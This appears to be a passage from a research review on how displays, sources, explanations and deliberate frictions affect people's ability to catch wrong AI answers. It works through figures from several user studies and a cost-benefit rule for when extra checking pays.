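Participants were significantly more accurate with all three interactive displays than with ordinary text on both accuracy measures, but they were not significantly faster with any of them. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time in its overall comparison of the four displays. This is probably a mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of displays are more reliable.

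Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, better than any group did. The first column therefore mostly measures how many errors people caught, and is a poor measure of how often they rejected a correct solution.

The scores for locating errors are more convincing, because a suspicious person can call any solution wrong but still has to pick the faulty step out of four to seven. The rise from 66% to 85% with the graph suggests that people really did find more errors.

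It is still unclear how much the graph would help in ordinary use. If 80 out of 100 solutions are right and the graph helps people catch 12 percentage points more of the wrong ones, they would make about 2.4 more correct judgements. That gain would disappear if they also rejected three percentage points more of the right solutions. Each person saw only one correct solution, which is too few to rule this out.

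The experiment also doesn't show which feature helped. The interactive displays did not differ significantly, so the benefit may have come from features they shared, such as the summary and the matching colors. Drawing the reasoning as a graph may not have been necessary.

### Missing steps are harder to spot

Displayed steps can show only the reasoning that the model wrote down. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice different kinds of error, including missing steps. They showed each of 800 people one image with a description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

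People reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it included invented details, but only 39% where it left out an important premise or step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Taking these false alarms into account, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions.

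The differences make sense given the work each check requires. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To notice an omission, they have to work out what a complete argument would contain. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models.

These results concern only errors in reasoning, because verdicts on moral questions are hard to check. Agreement with the verdict hardly changed when the reasoning left something out, averaging 4.00 on a seven-point scale versus 4.21 for sound reasoning. A step-by-step display would probably be less useful for spotting omissions unless it also listed what the argument needed.

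### When a tidy display lowers vigilance

A clear display can make an answer quicker to check but also make checking seem unnecessary. In the hard-maze example, following the highlighted path takes 15 seconds and has an expected benefit of 22 seconds. If the path looks so neat that users think the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, when it is actually wrong 20% of the time, the benefit they expect falls to 11 seconds. They will then stop checking, because 11 seconds is less than the time it takes to check.

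The most direct evidence on when explanations make answers easier to check comes from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). Models marked the key facts in a question with colors and used the same colors for those facts in the answer. The colors show which facts the answer uses, but not whether it uses them correctly. If a question asks how many pens are in 12 boxes of 8 and the answer adds 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them, the colors would still match.

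Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge ten answers each to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per question. Each student saw answers either with highlighting or with it removed. Half the answers in the pool were wrong.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 79% | 28% | 1.39 | −0.11 | 62 seconds |
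| Highlighting | 84% | 45% | 1.14 | −0.45 | 47 seconds |

With highlighting, people worked faster and accepted wrong answers more often, by 17 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the published spread between participants implies a standard error of about 7 points for that increase. On the same assumption, the shift towards accepting answers is fairly clear. Their measured ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) also fell, but that could be chance.

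Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlighting would still improve people's accuracy on whole datasets, because models are usually right. Based on the rates in the table, this is true when more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 80% are right, people would judge 78.6% of answers correctly with highlighting and 77.5% without it, but they would get 80% by accepting every answer. Highlighting saves about 15 seconds per answer, but accepting every answer would save more time.

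Park and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same risk. Confident wording reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39%, but did not change how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. That estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may also have prevented some false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues also used matching colors, but their participants found more errors. One likely reason is that nine out of ten solutions were wrong and participants had to name the faulty step, which encouraged them to look closely. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were right and participants only had to judge whether each answer was right.

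## Are sources and quoted evidence better than explanations?

Colored highlights and step-by-step reasoning are text the model produced, so they can't establish whether a stated fact is true. For the claim about vaccines and the climate, a page with emissions figures would be more useful than any rewording of the argument. But someone has to find the right page, open it and read it, and displays differ in how much of this work they leave to the user.

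### From the full source to an AI summary

One of the texts in *To Believe or Not To Believe* is an article about the capercaillie, a threatened grouse in Scotland. Leaving out carrion for predators reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%. A false AI answer claimed instead that breeding success had risen by 35% and that predator sightings had dropped by 70%. A user could check that answer in several ways, listed here from most to least work:

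| Display | What the reader has to do | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | Find the result somewhere in the article | Little, given enough time |
| Retrieved passages | Read a few paragraphs picked by a search program | Anything in the other paragraphs |
| Quoted snippet | Read a sentence or two | Context that changes the meaning |
| Link | Nothing, unless they open it | Everything, unless they open it |
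| AI summary of the evidence | Read the AI's account of the article | Any mistake in that account |

Readers who open a link have to search the full source, which takes more work than reading a snippet. An AI summary of the evidence is an ordinary explanation with references, so a reader who relies on it has to trust both the AI's answer and its description of the evidence.

### Links beside a chatbot's answer

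Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately and together. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

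| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Time when Theta was right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 63 / 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 65 / 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 74 / 83 seconds |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 78 / 86 seconds |

The first two values of d′ are negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This resulted from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept 12 of 32 questions, each of which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, although guessing would give 50%. Most people therefore already leaned towards the wrong answer, and Theta's wrong answers matched that leaning. The useful comparison is how much each display changed d′.

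Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept any answer. Sources shown without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The interaction between sources and the correctness of the answer was significant (p = 0.002), so sources did more than change people's overall willingness to accept answers. Kim and colleagues report no such interaction for explanations.

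The improvement was large compared with those in most of the experiments on explanations, but it started from a low point. Even with sources, people were barely better than chance at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, they also became more confident in their own answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although only 32% of those answers were correct.

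Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 9. At these rates, sources alone lead to more correct decisions than sources plus an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people would decide correctly 69% of the time with both, 66% with an explanation alone and 65% with sources alone. Accepting every answer would make them correct 80% of the time, which is to be expected because the questions were chosen to mislead people.

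People also had fewer questions left when they saw more material. They wrote a follow-up question for 65% of Theta's wrong answers when they saw neither feature. That fell to 26% when they saw both, and they said they were satisfied with the response for the rest.

### Most people don't open the links

Participants opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the display and on whether Theta was right. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that came with links. Participants were slightly less likely to open a link when there was also an explanation, but the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.086).

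| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links offered | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 |
| Links offered, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |

People who opened a link judged Theta's answers more accurately, and they took about twice as long per question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1). Participants chose whether to open links, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who does. Even after opening a source, they accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. The links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, so a reader who opens a good page may still miss the relevant line or believe the AI instead.

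Opening links also doesn't easily explain the whole benefit. Offering links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points overall, but people opened one for only a quarter of those answers. Opening links could explain the entire drop only if the people who did so would have accepted about 95% of the same answers without them. Just seeing the web addresses may have led some participants to reconsider. The gap between the first two rows may also be partly due to chance.

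People opened sources more often when they were being observed. Before the online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and these participants opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% online. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant at first accepted its answer but corrected it after checking the sources. Participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources.

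ChatGPT's responses included links for only 17 of the 48 tasks in the first part of that study, because participants rarely asked for them. The number rose to 30 in the second part, after the researchers gave examples of useful prompts, such as a request for supporting sources. However, participants changed their final answers in only three cases.

### Explanations that contain the evidence against themselves

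Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Another listed skin as containing a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

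People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions and 83.3% when the explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but the researchers did not plant them. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. According to the paper's introduction, people also relied on the answers with contradictory explanations less than on answers without any explanation. However, the main results imply an acceptance rate of 73.2% without an explanation, which is too close to 69.7% to show a difference.

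In all three cases, the explanation contained the facts needed to reject the answer, but people still accepted the answer seven times out of ten. The experiment never paired a right answer with a contradictory explanation, so it can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

### Full text, passages or a second AI

Users can choose whether to follow links to the evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* reports an experiment on people who do look at it. Each of the 162 participants checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. To check them, participants had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation.

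Participants had to click a button to see the supporting material. The researchers dropped a participant's responses to an article if that person had not opened the article or, in the groups with passages and explanations, had opened the material for fewer than four of the five answers. The results therefore mostly exclude people who accept answers without looking, who were the majority in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

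The paper gives only overall accuracy and acceptance as numbers, but the share of wrong answers accepted follows from them. With 70% of answers right,

f = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60.

For the explanation group, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 60%. The table uses the same method for the other groups, so its acceptance rates and values of d′ and c are approximate.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy | Time |
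|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.3 | 85.7% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.1 | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.2 | 80.8% | 25 seconds |

The explanation group caught far fewer errors than either of the other groups (p < 0.001), which is a clear disadvantage for anyone who has to keep errors out of a dataset. But sensitivity (d′) hardly differed between the three displays. Most of the difference came from the threshold for accepting an answer, because people who saw an explanation accepted nearly everything, including nearly every right answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.08).

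That comparison of d′ is rough for two reasons. The explanation group accepted close to 100% of right answers, and at that level a change of one percentage point moves d′ by about 0.2. Also, the researchers had asked the second model to justify each answer, but when the answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why it was wrong. Participants could have caught those errors just by following the explanation, so the group's d′ may reflect the second model's accuracy more than the participants' own judgement.

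The instructions also gave people a good reason to follow the explanation, because they described it as a different AI's account of why it thought the answer was correct or not after checking it. Someone who believes that a second system has independently checked an answer will reasonably accept it more readily, and may not suspect that the system was asked to argue for it. Participants in this group put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the group given the full article and 4.3 in the group given passages. They did not rate the explanation itself as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the passages.

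Passages also led people to reject more right answers. In a set of 100 answers with 30 wrong, people would reject about 11 right answers with passages, six with the full article and one with explanations. They would accept about six wrong answers with passages, eight with the article and 18 with explanations. At these rates, people would judge more answers correctly with passages than with explanations only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would judge 84% of answers correctly with passages and 92% with explanations, but would accept about three times as many wrong answers with explanations.

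The effect of the display also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as the location of a study, the display did not affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with an explanation (p = 0.02). They also seemed to do better with the full article than with passages, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). People accepted fewer of these longer answers with passages than with the full article. The researchers suggest that people tended to reject an answer when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. A list of threats to an animal may draw on paragraphs from all over an article, so finding only part of the list in the passages is weak evidence that the rest is false.

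### Evidence without the AI's verdict

A user fact-checking a chatbot usually has no single article that contains the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this harder task at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They defined the fact-checker's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

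The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people working without its help were right about 75.1%, even though they could search the web. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on.

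For the 280 uncertain sentences, they then compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 people. The evidence-only display showed search results and short quotations with their web addresses. Other displays added the AI's reasoning, verdicts, confidence or some combination of these. For d′ and c in the table, a rating counts as acceptance if it matched the AI's verdict, even when people couldn't see that verdict.

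| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 0.95 | −0.6 |

Only the display that showed evidence alone significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). It raised accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. As in many experiments with explanations, people had mainly become more willing to agree with the AI.

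Showing the verdict together with the confidence score also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong, even though the score was fairly accurate. With the verdict alone, the drop was smaller and not significant. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, and neither did a pair of outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. People shown the pair had the lowest overall accuracy, 64.9%, possibly because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display.

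An example from Jain and colleagues shows what readers gain from seeing the quotations themselves. The fact-checker assesses the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. In its reasoning, it compares an adult's daily need of 40 milligrams with 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams of strawberries. But one of its own quotations gives a general range of 5 to 50 milligrams for fresh strawberries. At the bottom of that range, 100 grams would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The claim may still be true, but someone who reads only the reasoning will not learn that the evidence varies so much.

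The advantage of evidence-only displays is less certain than the p-values suggest. The study compared nine displays against no help, so one result at p = 0.023 would not be surprising even if none of them worked, and the paper reports no correction for multiple comparisons. Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with people who could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.348).

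People took longer with any of the displays than without help, and longest with search results alone. In the experiment with animal articles, passages had saved time, probably because the alternative was to search a whole article. In this experiment, people without help could stop searching whenever they liked.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings of the uncertain sentences with the evidence-only display to measure how much the evidence would improve the combined system. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3% (p = 0.001). But the 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and people from earlier rounds could take part in the new one. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the increase.

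In a final round, they ran the displays at the same time with the same pool of people:

| Round | Help with uncertain sentences | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 89.3% |
| Later, with returning participants | Evidence only | 91.3% |
| Final | None | 90.3% |
| Final | Evidence only | 90.5% |
| Final | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The two-point gain had shrunk to 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Accuracy in the final round is not directly comparable with accuracy in earlier rounds, because each majority vote drew on fewer ratings. On the uncertain sentences, unaided individuals were now right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% when the researchers first compared the displays. Less practiced people had been about as accurate with the evidence. The unaided participants may have learned to find similar evidence on their own, or the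 less accurate ones may have stopped coming back.

The display that included everything had become harmful. People who saw it judged 70.0% of the uncertain sentences correctly, four percentage points fewer than people without help (p = 0.004). As people become more accurate than the AI at a task, they make more correct judgements that its verdicts can overturn.

Sending only uncertain answers to people also limits how many errors any display can expose. Based on the published accuracy figures, the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were in sentences it was confident about, and the combined system accepted those verdicts without human review. Even at 91.3% accuracy, roughly three quarters of the combined system's remaining errors would be ones that no person had reviewed.

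### When sources mislead

Kim and colleagues used only real and relevant sources, so their results show what links to good sources can do. They cite an evaluation in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented references on medical topics. Both studies tested older systems, so they show that these errors can happen, but not how often they happen now.

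In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers using language models of their choice to look for information. The sources behind an answer were still not always clear, and some answers did not faithfully represent their source. Observing 16 people can't establish an error rate, but these problems arose even though the participants were experienced researchers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* also cites an Australian lawyer penalized in 2025 over false AI-generated citations.

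Bad citations can also make careful readers reject right answers. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader opens every source and accepts an answer only if the source supports it. If the sources support 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, the reader makes the correct decision 92 times. Now suppose that many citations lead to irrelevant pages, so the sources support only 60 of the right answers and the same 4 wrong ones. The reader is then correct 76 times, fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting every answer unchecked.

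Software can catch some of these faults. Jain and colleagues checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI could not make one up. They still warned participants that the quoted evidence might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". An exact quotation can leave out the next sentence, which might say that a result held only for one small group. A program that only compares text won't detect the omission, and neither will a reader who sees only the quotation.

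A system's search method can unintentionally make its evidence one-sided. In the experiment with animal articles, the program searched for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, so a wrong answer affected which paragraphs people saw. This did little harm with short facts. If the AI says a study used drones with cameras, a search for "cameras" will probably also find the paragraph about the motion-activated cameras the study actually used. But if the AI makes a broad claim about the evidence on a medical treatment, a search for the words in that claim could return mainly pages that agree with it.

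Links can also make an answer look better supported to people who never open them. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that the presence of sources alone made answers more credible. When wrong answers had no explanation, adding three links raised the rated quality of their justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, although people opened a link for only 28% of those answers. Opening a link takes effort, and many users will make that effort only if they already have doubts, as the cost-benefit account of checking would predict.

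Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation, but did not test either change. Another option is to show the relevant passage beside the answer, so the user doesn't have to open the source and search for it. But the user then depends on the system to choose the right passage, and still needs a link to the full source to see what the passage leaves out.

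## When is the extra effort worth it?

Showing a relevant passage beside an answer saves people from searching for it, but they still have to read the passage. Other designs take extra time, require more thought, annoy people or lead them to reject correct answers. Even a design that helps people catch errors isn't worth using if the effort it requires outweighs the harm those errors would have done.

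### What frictions cost chatbot users

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, measured some of these costs with 24 people. Each person wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one text without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made harder to use:

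- The chatbot accepts only prompts of at least 20 words, and its reply is about half as long as the prompt.
- People have to draft their own response before they get a reply.
- The reply is visible only while people hold down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys.
- The reply disappears after 15 seconds, and people have to move a slider to see it again.
- The chatbot writes one sentence per turn.
- The chatbot replies only with questions.

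People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word minimum added 3.41 minutes and the questions added 2.96, so both roughly doubled the time. With each of the six frictions, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI. All six also increased workload and frustration. Frustration rose most with the 20-word minimum and the disappearing reply, and least when people drafted a response first. One participant said that having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" was "not a good trade-off".

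In return, people felt that the text was more their own, and most frictions helped them remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.78 with the one that only asked questions. But the writing topics required no factual knowledge, and Chen and Gero did not measure whether people noticed wrong answers.

Some of the added effort involved no thought about the topic. One participant met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the model had written. However, Ghosh and colleagues found that questions about a writing plan's assumptions reduced overreliance without making the task feel more demanding.

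### A break-even rule

Leaving time aside, a cautious design pays if the wrong answers people avoid would have cost more than the right ones they reject. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, Δh the fall in acceptance of right answers and Δf the fall in acceptance of wrong ones. For each answer the AI gives, people on average accept (1 − p) × Δf fewer wrong answers and reject p × Δh more right ones. The design therefore pays if

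cost of accepting a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a right one > p × Δh / [(1 − p) × Δf].

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of ChatGPT's right verdicts by 14 points and of its wrong ones by 21, compared with one-sided explanations. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, which gives

(0.78 × 0.14) / (0.22 × 0.21) ≈ 2.4.

Two-sided explanations were therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict did at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If ChatGPT had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the threshold would have been 12.7 times.

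The next table applies the rule to four results from earlier sections. Each row compares a design with a one-sided explanation.

| Design and task | Δh | Δf | Break-even ratio, AI right 78% | Break-even ratio, AI right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation, fact-checking | 14 points | 21 points | 2.4 | 12.7 |
| Two-sided explanation, exam problems | 6 points | 11 points | 2.0 | 10.8 |
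| Passages, fact-checking | 8 points | 19 points | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Passages, answers about threatened animals | 14 points | 41 points | 1.2 | 6.5 |

These ratios are rough. In the first row, the two falls have standard errors of about 5 and 8 points, so the true ratio at 78% could easily be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.

The ratios rise more than fivefold between the last two columns, although the designs are the same. A better AI makes fewer errors for people to catch and gives more right answers that they might wrongly reject. So a design that was worthwhile with a 2023 model may not be worthwhile with its successor. The exception is a design that lowers acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. Its break-even ratio is zero, so it is worthwhile however good the AI is, leaving aside the time it takes.

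The rule compares the harm of accepting a wrong answer with the harm of rejecting a correct one, so high stakes don't automatically favour caution. If a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis, the patient may suffer as much as if the doctor had accepted a wrong one. The ratio of the two harms is then close to 1, and none of the designs in the table would be worth the extra effort, even at 78%. By contrast, someone compiling a dataset may lose little by leaving out a correct entry, but a false one could spoil later analyses.

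### Adding the price of time

In Si and colleagues' study, participants took 2.53 minutes per claim with Wikipedia passages and 1.01 minutes with a one-sided explanation, a difference of 152 minutes over 100 claims. At ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%, people using the passages for those 100 claims would accept about four fewer wrong verdicts but reject about six more right ones than people using the explanation.

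Avoiding each wrong verdict therefore takes 36 extra minutes. If people also need five minutes to recover from each right verdict they reject, passages are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict loses them more than about 44 minutes. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, that figure rises to 200 minutes. Spending this long might be reasonable for a claim in a court filing, but few people would do it to settle an argument about baseball.

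Much of that time probably went on reading. Each claim came with ten passages averaging 188 words, or nearly 1,900 words in total. In the experiment with articles about threatened animals, people saw only three paragraphs and took eight seconds longer than with an AI explanation. If 78% of the answers were right, 100 answers would take about 13 extra minutes, and people would accept nine fewer wrong answers. That is about a minute and a half for each error avoided, compared with 36 minutes in the fact-checking experiment. The larger drawback is that people would also reject 11 more right answers.

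The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of paragraphs may not explain the whole gap. Still, a designer who wants people to check answers against evidence can save them a lot of time by selecting the evidence well.

### Saving the effort for doubtful answers

Not every answer has to require extra effort from the user. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is likely to be correct and the raw passages when it is likely to be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a similar approach, adaptive explanations. Bansal and colleagues tested these and found them not significantly better than a confidence score.

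In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Its confidence is low for 100 answers, of which 35 are wrong, and high for the other 900, of which 15 are wrong. The table shows the results of replacing one-sided explanations with passages for some or all of the answers, assuming the same effects per answer as in Si and colleagues' experiment.

| Answers shown with passages | Extra time | Fewer wrong answers accepted | More right answers rejected |
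|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 25 hours | 9.5 | 76 |
| Only the 100 unsure ones | 2.5 hours | 6.7 | 5 |

Showing passages only when the AI's confidence is low keeps 70% of the benefit, takes a tenth of the time, and leads people to reject far fewer right answers. But it gives them no extra help with the 15 errors the AI makes with high confidence. Such errors were more than half of the total for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker.

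The example also assumes that passages help as much with doubtful answers as with others, which may be too optimistic. ChatGPT judged 80.4% of Si and colleagues' claims correctly when the passages contained all the necessary evidence, and 67.6% when some was missing. People who relied on the passages were also less accurate when evidence was missing. A system that switched to passages whenever its answer was doubtful would often show people passages that couldn't settle the question. Searching again might be better in such cases.

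A system can also add a step that takes extra effort depending on the stakes, which requires no estimate of the AI's confidence. Suppose a pharmacist uses an assistant to look up doses and a supplier's opening hours. If accepting a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one, two-sided explanations with the effects in the first table would be worthwhile even when the AI is right 95% of the time. If a mistake about opening hours is only twice as bad, they would be worthwhile only if the AI were right less than 75% of the time. However, a general-purpose chatbot often lacks information about what someone will do with an answer.

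### Counter-explanations at moments of high trust

A third way to choose the moment is to track the user's trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons to doubt the AI's answer only when their trust in the AI was high. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

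In a preliminary study, doctors' trust in an AI predicted how they treated its next piece of advice. When doctors and the AI initially disagreed, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust thus seems to work much like an acceptance threshold that shifts during a session.

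In the main experiment on overreliance, GPT-4o wrote counter-explanations that supported the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. One group never saw them, another always did, and a third saw them only when their most recent trust rating was above 8. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses.

At moments of high trust, the targeted counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20% compared with no counter-explanations. These effects were significant for the doctors and for laypeople using either a well-calibrated or an overconfident AI. Counter-explanations helped less when people always saw them. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less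 closely when every answer comes with one.

The targeted version seems to have done more than make people cautious. Srinivasan and Thomason also added overreliance and underreliance together, and the total fell by 19–36%. Overreliance fell by at most 23%, so in at least one setting people must also have rejected fewer right answers. A published example may show why. The AI correctly says that water dissolves salts because its molecules are strongly polar, and the counter-explanation is that a low pH could help dissolve certain salts. Readers can see that this objection is weak, which may make them more confident in the answer.

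But the comparison at moments of high trust was not fully randomized. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but each group's experience then affected when its members came to trust the AI, so the people who reported high trust after seeing counter-explanations may have differed from those who reported it without them. The benefits were smaller across all disagreements with the AI, at any level of trust. The samples were also small. When the researchers scored each person separately, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough disagreements at the relevant level of trust.

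The pause may also explain some of the benefit. In a related experiment, people whose trust was high had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision, and this alone reduced their overreliance. When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason found that one-sided explanations reduced underreliance, but a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

Another experiment tested the combined approach with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people per group. Overreliance at moments of high trust was 42.4% with targeted explanations, compared with 56.4% without them. To get counter-explanations, the system generated ten answers to each question and could use the reasoning from any that chose the other option. When all ten agreed, it had no counter-explanation to show. Whether users saw one therefore depended partly on the model's uncertainty, so the experiment can't show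 how much of the improvement came from responding to trust.

Outside an experiment, few people will rate their trust after every answer, and they often won't find out whether the answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from behaviour and results, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. The estimates' correlations with people's own ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, and none reliably identified when trust was high or low.

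Even a perfect measure of trust would not be enough to decide when to intervene, because people may be right to trust an AI that makes few mistakes.

### Do people learn to click through?

The laypeople in those experiments typically spent about 15 minutes with the AI, but someone who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises this possibility for standard AI disclaimers. It also suggests that people may take a sentence such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and so trust the answer more.

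Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a way to measure such changes. They compare people who have had a form of help for every decision so far with people who are getting it for the first time. The difference in outcomes is the habituation effect, and

total effect = effect at first use + habituation effect.

If a warning prevents 10 errors per 100 decisions when people first see it but only 3 after a month, the habituation effect is −7. The effect can also be positive, for example if people learn which warnings deserve attention.

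An ordinary trial, in which one group always has the warning and the other never does, measures only the total effect. To separate the two parts, researchers need some people to start using the design later than others, so that they can compare new and experienced users at the same point in the trial. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend removing the help for some people partway through, to see whether their unaided decisions have improved or worsened. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

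In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) observed 45 frequent users' own chatbot use for two weeks. A browser extension sent each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to another model for checking. If that model found a problem, such as a possibly invented fact or unjustified certainty, the extension added a coloured label below the reply. Users could click the label for an explanation or ignore it. The extension hid the labels in the first week and showed them in the second.

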